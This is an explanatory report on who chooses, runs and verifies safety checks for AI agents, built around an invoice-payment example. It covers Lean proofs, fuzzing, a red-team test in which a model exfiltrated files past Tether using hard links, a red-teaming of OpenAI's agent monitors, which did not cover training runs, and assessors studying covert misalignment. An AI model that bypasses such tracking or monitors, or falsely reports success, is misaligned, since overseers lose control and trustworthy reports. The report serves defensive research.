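A proof can cover runs of any length. Sistla and colleagues used one to check the policy that Tether, their system for staging an agent's commands, enforces on coding agents. The policy has 24 rules, with long lists of permitted paths and exceptions, and few readers could tell by inspection whether some combination of them lets a secret out. So they stated separately what the rules are supposed to achieve and proved, in the proof language Lean, theorems of this form:

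∀a ¬bad( exec_Π(S₀, a) )

- Π is the policy and S₀ is the starting state.
- a is any finite sequence of actions.
- exec_Π(S₀, a) is the state after those actions have run under the policy.
- bad describes the states that must never occur.

The proof is by induction, as with the invariant about total payments. One of the bad states is an agent that has seen secret data. Tether labels data Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order, and keeps a single label, T, for everything the agent has seen so far. T starts at Sensitive or lower. Only two of the eleven kinds of action, reading a resource and receiving data from the network, can change T. Both raise T to the new data's label if that label is higher, but the rules allow them only if the new data's label is at most Sensitive. So no permitted action can raise T above Sensitive, however long the run.

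The full theorem is stronger, since it also covers the secret data themselves and not just their labels. It is the first of seven invariants that Sistla and colleagues proved for their policy:

| Invariant | What holds on every permitted run |
|---|---|
| No secret access | Secret data never reach an agent that started without any |
| No tainted escalation | An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data cannot gain extra privileges |
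| System integrity | No action changes a protected system path, apart from listed exceptions |
| No tainted protected edits | An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data cannot change protected paths other than caches |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stay on local machines, and sensitive data go only there or to the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | No data go to a blocked address |
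| Host allowlist | If a task has a list of permitted addresses, the agent contacts only those, local machines and the application's services |

A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checks each step, so nobody has to trust the model. If the model can't find a proof, it searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a bad state, and Lean checks that too. The researchers also repeated the check whenever they revised the policy. This is useful because the obvious way to reduce false alarms is to add an exception, and an exception can allow a path to a bad state that no test covers. A reviewer still has to decide whether these seven statements are the right ones, but that is easier than judging 24 rules with exceptions.

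The theorem is about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", which Tether has to infer from system calls. If Tether misses a copy, the label does not move with the data, and even a correct policy allows the upload.

Sistla and colleagues tested this layer by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Each test starts from a planned flow of data, such as "the inventory goes into a temporary file, then into the report, and then to a website". The test software sends this plan directly to the policy engine to get the correct verdict and labels. It then turns the plan into a real script, choosing at random among the many ways to copy data on Linux, and runs the script through Tether. A difference between the two results reveals an error in the tracing.

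They also had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get past Tether. In ten tasks, it tried to send out a protected file or alter a protected path. The attacks exposed copying methods that Tether did not track, including hard links, which give a file a second name. The share of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether. However, a second check discarded any command outside the range of actions that Tether models, so the zero applies only within that range, and a real attacker would look for its limits.

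The payment service also translates its input, though less. A generator could produce the same bill numbered as 8812, 08812, "8812 " with a trailing space, and INV-8812, have the manager approve every version, and confirm that the service pays only one. It could run the same test with the amount written as 4,200.00 and 4.200,00, since a poorly written program would read the second as four dollars and twenty cents.

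### What a failed test means

Suppose one of these tests reports a violation. The fault may lie in the payment service, but it may also lie in the policy or in the test. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, needed a way to sort such reports when they examined the protocols through which agents connect to tools and to one another. They turned the written specifications into models, searched them for states that broke one of eleven security principles, and replayed some of the resulting sequences against working software. Here are their categories, applied to the invoice agent:

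| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC-FAIL | The requirement is missing or too weak | No rule forbids paying an invoice that a credit note has cancelled |
| IMPL-FAIL | The requirement forbids it, but the software allows it | The service pays 8812 and 08812 as two bills |
| BOTH-FAIL | The requirement is weak and the software is unsafe too | No rule covers credit notes, and the live service pays the cancelled invoice |
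| MODEL-FAIL | The model contains a false assumption | In the model the bank may execute one request twice, which the real bank never does |
| AMBIGUITY-FAIL | The text does not settle what should happen | The policy requires "a manager's approval", and a deputy approved the invoice |

Sorting a report takes two checks. Replaying the steps on a test copy of the payment service shows whether the real software misbehaves, and rereading the policy shows whether it forbade the behaviour. Ambiguous cases should go to the policy's owner, because a programmer who settles them alone is unknowingly setting company policy.

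What a violation shows also depends on where the requirement comes from. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, requires servers to sanitize the output of their tools. Zheng and Zhang found that the reference software does not do this, so it breaches the standard. Another protocol, A2A, places no limit on how far an agent may pass on permissions it has received. The researchers' principle is stricter than that standard, so the violation is a reason to improve the design, not evidence of a faulty implementation. Their total of 33 violations across five protocols includes both kinds, so it should not be read as the number of bugs.

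Two of their practices would suit the invoice agent's company. First, they searched for violations of each principle separately, because their search program stops at the first violation it finds. Second, they tested combinations of protocols. In models that joined protocols through a shared bridge, 20 of 21 security conditions failed, and none of those failures appeared in any protocol on its own. In one failure, a sensitive operation skipped a consent step by going through the protocol that has no such step. The company's payment service and approvals system may likewise each pass their own tests but apply different rules, for example if only one of them treats an approval as expired at midnight local time.

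### How many alarms are real

A detection rate and a false alarm rate do not tell a company how many of its alarms will be real. That also depends on the base rate, the share of runs that are unsafe to begin with. If the base rate is b, the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f, then the share of flagged runs that are unsafe is

bd / ( bd + (1 − b)f ).

The table assumes 10,000 runs, 100 of them unsafe, and applies the pair of rates given earlier for each of two checkers, the five general approval rules and Tether. The two pairs come from different benchmarks, so they only illustrate the arithmetic and cannot rank the checkers.

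| | 70.1% detection, 29.3% false alarms | 100% detection, 4.7% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs flagged | 70 | 100 |
| Safe runs flagged | 2,901 | 465 |
| All flagged runs | 2,971 | 565 |
| Share of flagged runs that are unsafe | 2.4% | 18% |

Even the checker that misses nothing produces more than four false alarms for every real one. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged run, the review takes about 47 hours for the second checker and 248 hours for the first. A checker that misses nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1% for half its alarms to be real. If only 10 runs in 10,000 are unsafe, 2% of the second checker's alarms are real.

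This is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. The AgentDojo recordings behind the first pair of rates contain almost sixteen successful attacks for every harmless run, and about 97% of the flagged runs were attacks. In the example, the same rules with the same error rates give 2.4% because attacks make up a much smaller share of the runs.

Error rates can also change from one set of runs to another. Claude Code's Auto Mode, the model-based checker that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether, flagged 5.7% of harmless runs in one of their two collections and 35.3% in the other. A company should therefore measure the false alarm rate on its own work. This is easier than measuring detection, since most of last month's runs were harmless and someone can look through the flagged ones. If the company had no known attacks, it has to use seeded ones to measure detection.

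The general rules would be impractical for the invoice agent, because at a thousand payments a month they would stop almost 300 good ones. The payment service should stop far fewer, because it compares each request with protected records and relies little on guesswork. When it does refuse a harmless payment, the cause will usually be a late approval or an outdated register entry, which somebody needs to correct anyway.

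### A trial with radiology agents

The study by Eminovic and colleagues is one of the few to measure rules and a model-based checker on the same tasks, with ordinary mistakes instead of attacks. It tested six agents in a simulated hospital information system, where they summarised who had been told about a finding, prepared notes for meetings about cancer patients, and updated the status of follow-up examinations. Two agents ran on commercial models (GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5) and four on open models (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3).

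The researchers wrote 48 synthetic patient cases. For 43 of them, they made a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a letter from another hospital that named the wrong side of the body. The documents contained no instructions to the agent, so these were not planted attacks. Each of the six agents worked through all 91 variants under three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 episodes.

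In the first set, the system checked only permissions and basics such as whether the input was valid and belonged to the right patient. The second added eleven fixed rules, which tested whether a cited source existed and was current, or whether the records supported a claim that somebody was informed. The third added a language model, Gemma-4-31B, which read each proposed entry along with the sources and looked for problems such as "possible" turning into "definite". When an action was blocked, the agent was told why and could revise the action twice.

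Three radiologists had decided which statements were required, permitted or forbidden in each case. Neither the agents nor the checker had access to this reference. A program that used no language model compared each entry with the reference. The main measure was the share of episodes with at least one high-severity error, one that could immediately affect the patient's care.

| Safeguards | Episodes with a high-severity error | 95% confidence interval |
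|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 12.7% to 26.2% |
| With rules | 16.7% | 11.0% to 22.3% |
| With rules and a model checker | 13.2% | 8.0% to 18.4% |

The intervals are wide because the 1,638 episodes reuse the same 48 cases and so are not independent. The cases also varied greatly in difficulty. With permissions only, 21 cases caused no high-severity error in any of the six agents, and three caused one in all six. Eminovic and colleagues therefore treated the 48 cases as the sample.

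The comparisons between safeguards are more precise than the separate rates, because every case appears under all three. The rules lowered the error rate by 2.8 percentage points, but the interval runs from a 6.1-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase, so they may have made no difference. Adding the model checker lowered it by another 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). Together they lowered it by 6.2 points (3.0 to 9.5), or about a third. These figures are averages over the six agents, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. They could not show an effect for any single agent.

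The safeguards did not noticeably reduce task success. It rose by 3.3 points with the rules and by another 1.6 with the model checker, though both intervals include zero. A drop of more than about 2.5 points at either step would be hard to reconcile with the data.

Yet most blocks were mistaken. Block precision, the share of blocked actions that would have been violations, was 36% for the rules (71 of 196 blocks) and 32% with the model checker added (191 of 595). Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from one cautious default, which rejected any claim about status for which nobody had defined a test. The blocks did little harm because the agents could revise their work and try again. If each block had gone to a person, the setup with the model checker would have caused 404 unnecessary interruptions in 546 episodes.

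Block precision also depends on the agent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the fewest high-severity errors, in 7.3% of episodes with permissions only, and only 11% of the rules' blocks on it were justified, compared with 73% for Gemma-4-31B. A company that upgrades its agent may see block precision fall because the new agent makes fewer errors, even though the checker is no worse.

A justified block did not guarantee a good outcome either. Of 170 episodes with at least one justified block, 41 still ended with a high-severity error. Sometimes the agent removed the statement that had triggered the block and sent the misleading content again. Episodes could also end well after unnecessary blocks. In a case about a collapsed lung, where an outside letter named the wrong side, the checker blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times, each time unnecessarily, and the summary never went into the record. The agent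 then asked for clarification, as it should have, and finished without a high-severity error. Counting blocks or good outcomes would have given the wrong idea of how well the checker assessed the case.

### Errors that comply with every rule

With both safeguards in place, 17.4% of the episodes with misleading information still ended in a high-severity error. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of these episodes, about equally often whether or not an error followed, and they cited it for 58% of the wrong statements they wrote.

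This explains why the rules helped so little. An entry that says the left lung collapsed, and cites a real, current letter saying the same, passes every test of whether the source exists and is up to date. But the letter is wrong, and the hospital's own report says it was the right lung. To catch the error, a checker has to compare the two sources and know which one to trust.

The researchers repeated the experiment for two of the agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, with a more capable checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in place of Gemma. High-severity errors did not fall; the estimated change was an increase of 2.1 points, with an interval from −4.3 to +8.4. The new checker blocked 135 actions, compared with 240 before, and 28% of its blocks were justified, compared with 32%. With two agents and a single run, the test could have missed a modest benefit. The result fits the researchers' explanation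 that the remaining errors look well supported to any reader who has only these documents.

One proposed check flags statements that conflict with another source, and another requires a person to confirm before an agent closes a task. The high-severity errors all occurred when an agent wrote an entry (45%) or reported the task as complete (55%), and none occurred during reading, so a checker can concentrate on those two moments.

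The invoice agent has errors of this kind too. If a manager approves a bill for 500 boxes of paper but the warehouse received only 50, the payment still satisfies all five invariants. The approval is real, the supplier is in the register and the amount matches. No test of the payment service will find this error, because the service is working as designed. The company needs a rule that compares the invoice with the delivery note before the manager approves it.

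### Testing the grader

All of these error rates depend on the grader, the program or person that decides which runs were really unsafe, and graders make mistakes too. In the tests on brackets and cooling plates described earlier, a wrong answer key caused a checker's failure to be counted as a correct result. A faulty grader is worse than a faulty checker in one respect, because developers adjust the checker until it agrees with the grader.

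The scripted pairs used by Eminovic and colleagues are a good defence, but they test only the mistakes the researchers thought of. No independent radiologist reviewed how the program scored the agents' actual episodes. The program also ignored free text, where an agent could have written something dangerous, though the researchers screened that text separately and found no further high-severity errors.

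Before the company trusts its own grader, it should test the grader on four fake agents. The first does nothing. The second also does nothing but reports that it has paid every invoice. The third pays correctly but in an unusual order, and the fourth pays every approved invoice plus one unapproved bill for $12. The grader should pass only the third agent. If it passes the first, it probably checks only for forbidden actions. If it fails the third, it is comparing steps with a script instead of testing the invariants. After these tests, an accountant can grade thirty real runs without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the company can investigate every disagreement.

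## Who is responsible for choosing, running and verifying the checks

For the invoice agent's checks, the manager lists test cases with their correct verdicts, a developer writes the payment service, two administrators maintain its rules, and an accountant grades a sample of runs. Together they have four duties: choosing a property, implementing it, running the check, and verifying that the check is adequate. In a small company, one person may do all four, and then nobody else is likely to notice their mistakes.

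The PocketOS deletion shows how each duty can fail separately. Railway, the cloud provider, had chosen a sensible property, that users get 48 hours to undo a deletion, but implemented it only in its dashboard. PocketOS ran no check on what its access tokens could do. Nothing in the founder's account suggests that anyone had verified the backups by trying to restore the database without the original volume.

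### What each party knows and wants

Five parties could take on these duties. The table describes them for an agent that a company buys from a software firm.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves across many customers | Training and terms of use | Gains from wide use and loses reputation after a public failure |
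| Builder of the agent | The agent's tools and the ways it tends to fail | The agent's code, and often a built-in checker | Sells completed work, so a blocked action can look like a defect |
| Owner of the tool or data, such as a bank | What each request does to its own system | The last step before the effect | Wants few losses, but also few complaints about delays |
| Deployer | Which losses matter and what an approval means | Permissions, and whether the agent runs at all | Keeps the savings and bears much of the loss |
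| Outside assessor | How similar systems have failed elsewhere | Only its own report | Earns a fee or a reputation, and may lose access after an unwelcome finding |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. An AI company that runs its own agents on its own servers is the model developer, builder, deployer and owner. The invoice agent's company is the deployer and also owns the approvals table and the supplier register.

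### The deployer as author of the rules

The best argument for letting the deployer choose the properties is that only the deployer has the necessary facts. Writing the rule "no payment without a manager's approval for the same invoice, supplier and amount" requires knowing who the managers are and where they record approvals. The daily cap of $50,000 reflects how much the company can afford to lose. The deployer also bears the consequences of most mistakes, which gives it a reason to choose carefully. GitHub divides responsibility this way in the managed settings for its coding assistant, building the mechanism and letting each customer's administrator set the policy.

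But a deployer may not understand its own systems well enough to choose the checks. The founder of PocketOS did not know what the company's access token could do. Most small firms have nobody who can list irreversible losses and work backwards to the checks that would prevent them. These firms need safe defaults from the builder and the owners of the tools, so that they only have to decide which to change.

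A deployer also has little reason to prevent losses that fall on other people. The PocketOS deletion hit rental firms and their customers too, and the maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test had never agreed to take part. If deployers wrote rules only against their own losses, nobody would write rules to protect these people. Some properties therefore have to come from the law, tool owners and model developers' terms of use.

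The parties can combine their rules by letting each one add restrictions but not remove anyone else's, so an action goes ahead only if every party's rules permit it. This works for safety properties because Schneider's method combines mechanisms so that they enforce all their policies together. But one overcautious party can stop useful work for everybody. The deployer should record whose rule blocked each action, because only the deployer can add up the useful work lost.

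### The owner of the resource as enforcer

The owner of a resource has the last chance to stop an action, and it receives every request, whether from an approved tool, a raw web command or a forgotten script. For example, if the invoice agent's company asks its bank to limit outgoing transfers to $50,000 a day, the limit holds even if the payment service fails or a thief steals its credential. The owner's fix also protects all its customers at once. When Railway added the 48-hour delay to its API, the delay covered agents whose deployers had never thought about deletion.

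But the owner often can't tell whether an action is legitimate. A bank receives an amount and an account number, but not the manager's approval. Railway can delay a deletion, but it doesn't know whether the customer wants the data deleted. No single owner can follow data from one system to another, either. The file service records the agent opening a rival's price list and the email provider handles a message to the paper supplier, but neither can connect the two.

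Owners' interests can also affect which safeguards they choose. They may leave out a delay because it annoys customers, or decline to keep deleted volumes for two days because that costs money. An online marketplace could also refuse a competitor's shopping agent and call it a safety measure.

Positive pay, a long-established bank service, shows how to combine the deployer's knowledge with the owner's control. A company sends its bank a list of the cheques it has written. When someone presents a cheque, the bank checks its number and amount against the list and asks the company about any mismatch.

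The invoice agent's company could ask its bank for a similar arrangement for transfers. The approvals system would send the bank a list of approved accounts and amounts each afternoon, and the bank would release only the transfers that match. This would catch an error in the payment service, because the list does not pass through it, but not an invoice that the manager should never have approved.

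### Implementing and running the check

The agent's builder is the obvious candidate to implement the rules, because it knows what every tool call looks like. But it is also the party most likely to repeat its own mistakes in the checker. If it thinks that a credit note is a kind of invoice, both the agent and the checker will probably treat it as one. The builder also has a commercial reason to keep blocks rare, because its customers judge it by how much work the agent completes. The company can use the builder's descriptions of the tools but have a different developer write the payment service, and test the result against the manager's cases.

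A model developer can make violations less frequent by training the model to ask before it acts, but cannot check a particular payment against a table the developer has never seen. The developer is more useful as a source of warnings, for example that a new version of the model more often reports success after a tool has failed.

The deployer usually runs the check, since somebody has to answer alarms, approve rule changes and find out why a test failed. Whoever runs it also has to know which activity it covers. OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents for signs that they are acting against the company's intentions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of this system by one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, a safety research group. When the test began on 21 July 2026,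 OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) explains that the company has since extended its monitoring to these runs.

A monitor raises no alarms about runs it does not receive, so its log will not reveal that they are missing. For the invoice agent, the nightly match with the bank statement can reveal missing runs. Somebody other than the administrators should repeat the match occasionally, because administrators who found a gap would have to report their own oversight.

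### Three kinds of independence

The question of who should verify critical software long predates AI agents. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, distinguishes three kinds of independence.

Technical independence means that the verifiers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools where possible and first test any tool they have to share with the developers, because a fault in it could hide the same error from both groups. A technically independent verifier of the payment service would write test payments based on the company's policy before looking at the developer's tests.

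Managerial independence means that the verifiers belong to a separate organisation, decide for themselves what to examine and how, and report their findings without needing the developers' permission. If the developer can tell the accountant to leave out the old salary script, the accountant lacks this independence.

Financial independence means that the developers do not control the verification budget. If they did, they could cut tests when a project is late and short of money.

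NASA applies all three. In 1993 it set up a centre for independent verification in Fairmont, West Virginia, on recommendations made after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The programme answers to the agency's safety office, which also funds it, so a mission cannot cut the budget of the people who check its software. NASA requires independent verification for its largest projects and for others that its safety chief selects. The analysts check whether the software does what it should, does nothing it shouldn't, and responds correctly when conditions are bad. Project managers must answer every problem the analysts raise and track it until it is closed.

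This last requirement takes little effort to adopt. If the accountant reports that the service treats 8812 and 08812 as two invoices, the developer has to fix the fault or explain in writing why it is harmless, and the accountant sees the answer.

Full independence is expensive, and independent verifiers can still make the same mistakes. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still misunderstood the same geometry. Separation mainly removes the pressure to overlook an error. The verifier also needs different evidence, such as delivery notes from the warehouse, to find errors that several competent people would make.

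### Assessors inside AI companies

AI developers have begun to let outside assessors work on their premises. The assessors examine the developers' own models and safeguards, not a customer's payment rules, but these arrangements are the most detailed current examples of how much independence an assessor can negotiate.

In October 2026, Anthropic started giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise, independence and holding no equity in the company being evaluated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information,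 and it decides what falls into those categories.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four assessors, which it lists in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
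- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed.
- Transluce reviews OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. A contractor helps to improve a product rather than judging whether it is good enough, which is a verifier's job.

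Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the conditions of each pilot. The table compares these with METR's conditions at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
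| Access | Similar to that of internal risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records |
| What the developer can keep out of print | Sensitive information in predefined categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
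| What the assessor can still disclose | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions limit its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

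OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable.

By the standard of IEEE 1012, these assessors have a good deal of technical independence, because they did not build the models and Transluce can use some of its own tools. Their managerial independence is weaker, because OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also receives the unredacted report, so somebody above the developers learns everything the assessors found, which is close to what the standard recommends.

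Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where METR took no payment but received free use of models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need fees from developers, but it still needs their permission for access.

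Assessors with a right to publish may still be unable to share much of their evidence. In METR's first results, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

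The terms of an earlier review were stricter, since Anthropic could have vetoed it altogether, but Anthropic removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The assessors relied only on an internal report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal. Deeper access can help assessors reach better conclusions, but readers may be able to check less of the reasoning behind them.

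In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants METR. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

The objection that assessors lack authority is hard to answer, because none of the published terms lets an assessor stop a training run or a release. Assessors' ties to the companies they assess matter too, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please its host would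 probably not have published that finding. Public funding could make assessors less dependent on the companies. Anthropic's target date for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators is 15 December 2026, according to EconoTimes.

These assessments cannot replace a deployer's own. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face warns, according to EconoTimes, that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. METR's findings about Claude, for example, do not show whether the invoice agent's payment service counts duplicate invoices correctly.

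### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act assigns some of the four duties, but mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and judging whether a person is creditworthy. Paying a company's suppliers is not on the list, so these duties probably don't apply to the invoice agent. They would apply if the same company used an agent to rank job applications.

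The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both.

| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the system's life | Public bodies and some private deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |
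| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign people who have the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Monitoring | Collect data on how the system performs in use and report serious incidents to the authorities | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use and give notice if the system presents a risk |

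These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed on a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts.

The Act leaves the choice of properties largely to the provider. It requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. The provider also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail, and delays in writing them were one of the main reasons for the postponement. Even a complete set of standards might not help with an ordinary payment error, because the risk management that the Act requires concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, not a company's financial losses.

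The law also does little to separate verification from development. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses whether its own system complies, with no outside body involved. A provider that has overlooked a risk may therefore pass its own assessment in good faith.

The provider of a recruitment agent would have to consider discrimination as a risk to fundamental rights. But somebody must still decide whether to compare rejection rates between men and women, how large a gap is acceptable, and how many applications to measure it over. The deployer knows its applicants and should ask for these numbers before it buys the system.

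### When a person's approval is a real check

In many designs, the last check is a person who clicks "approve". Whether this prevents anything depends on what the person can see, how many requests they get and what happens when they refuse one.

A person who has to rely on the agent's summary adds little to the check. If the agent asks "Pay $4,200 to the paper supplier for invoice 8812?", it has chosen the wording and decided what to leave out. The manager in the example is more useful because she approves the invoice itself before the agent acts. The approvals page should show the invoice beside the purchase order and the delivery note, all from records that the agent cannot edit. The manager can then see that the supplier billed for 500 boxes and delivered 50.

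The approval covers only the version of the invoice that the manager saw, and silence has to count as a refusal.

Volume is a harder problem. Suppose the manager receives 1,000 invoices a month and 10 of them are wrong. Checking them at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, and 990 of the invoices have no error to find. People are bad at spotting rare errors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search pictures for a tool among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The manager's miss rate may be higher or lower because reading invoices is a different task, but a similar drop in attention is likely.

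False alarms make it worse. Most blocks in the radiology trial were unnecessary, and after a few weeks of such alerts many people would approve requests without reading them. The company should use programs to check everything they can, such as whether the account matches the register, and leave the manager the questions that need judgement, such as whether the company ordered the goods.

A second approver helps more when the two approvers check different things. For example, warehouse staff can confirm that the goods arrived, and the manager can confirm the price. If both look at the same page and each trusts the other to have read it, the second approver helps less than it seems.

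An approver also needs to be free to refuse. A manager whose bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly has a reason to click "approve", and a junior clerk may not dare to hold up an invoice that the chief executive wants paid. The EU AI Act addresses this problem by requiring that overseers have authority as well as competence.

The company can test its approvers the same way it tests its programs. Each month, the accountant mixes ten false invoices in with the real ones, some with a wrong quantity and some for goods nobody ordered. The false invoices list one of the company's own bank accounts, so the company loses no money if the manager approves one. If the manager catches all 30 in three months, the miss rate for errors of this kind is probably below about 10%. If the manager approves eight of them, the approval step is weaker than it looks, and the company should send the manager fewer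 invoices or improve the approval page before blaming the manager. The manager should know that the company runs these tests, but not when.

### Dividing the work for the invoice agent

The company now has to assign the duties to people. It has a finance director, a manager who approves invoices, an accounts clerk who maintains the supplier register, two administrators and an external accountant. The accountant reports to the company's owners, who fix the fee in advance so that it does not depend on the findings.

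Exceptions need as much care as the rules, because an attacker who can obtain one does not need to bypass the checks. Only the daily cap allows exceptions, and each one covers a single invoice on a single day. The finance director records it in a table that the agent cannot edit, and the payment service still applies every other rule. If the bank enforces the same limit, the finance director also has to ask the bank to raise it for that day. Nobody can grant an exception for an invoice that they approved themselves.

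The other four invariants have no exceptions because each has an ordinary remedy. If an approval is missing, the manager can give one. If the bank returns a payment, the administrators record that it failed, and the service can then pay the invoice. A new bank account becomes usable after three days. If a credential has too much power, the administrators replace it with a weaker one.

The company also distinguishes a refused request from a violation that got through. A refusal usually needs only a correction, but if money was sent without approval, someone has to call the bank within minutes, while it may still be able to recall the transfer.

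| Task | Who is responsible | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the properties | Finance director | Consults the manager, the clerk and the warehouse; the agent's builder can propose rules but not remove them |
| Implementing them | A developer who does not maintain the agent; the bank for its own daily limit | The manager writes the test cases before seeing the code |
| Running the checks | The two administrators | They cannot approve invoices or edit the supplier register |
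| Verifying that the checks are adequate | External accountant, with a security tester once a year | They choose what to examine, and the developer answers every finding in writing |
| Granting an exception to the daily cap | Finance director | One invoice, one day, with a written reason that the accountant later reviews |
| Releasing urgent payments while the service is down | Finance director | Only from the approvals table, with a second person checking the account number |
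| Hearing of a refused payment | Manager, on the same day | The clerk too, if the problem is in the supplier register |
| Hearing of a violation that got through | Finance director and the bank at once; the owners and the accountant within a day | The administrators suspend the agent, and its builder receives the trace without confidential data |
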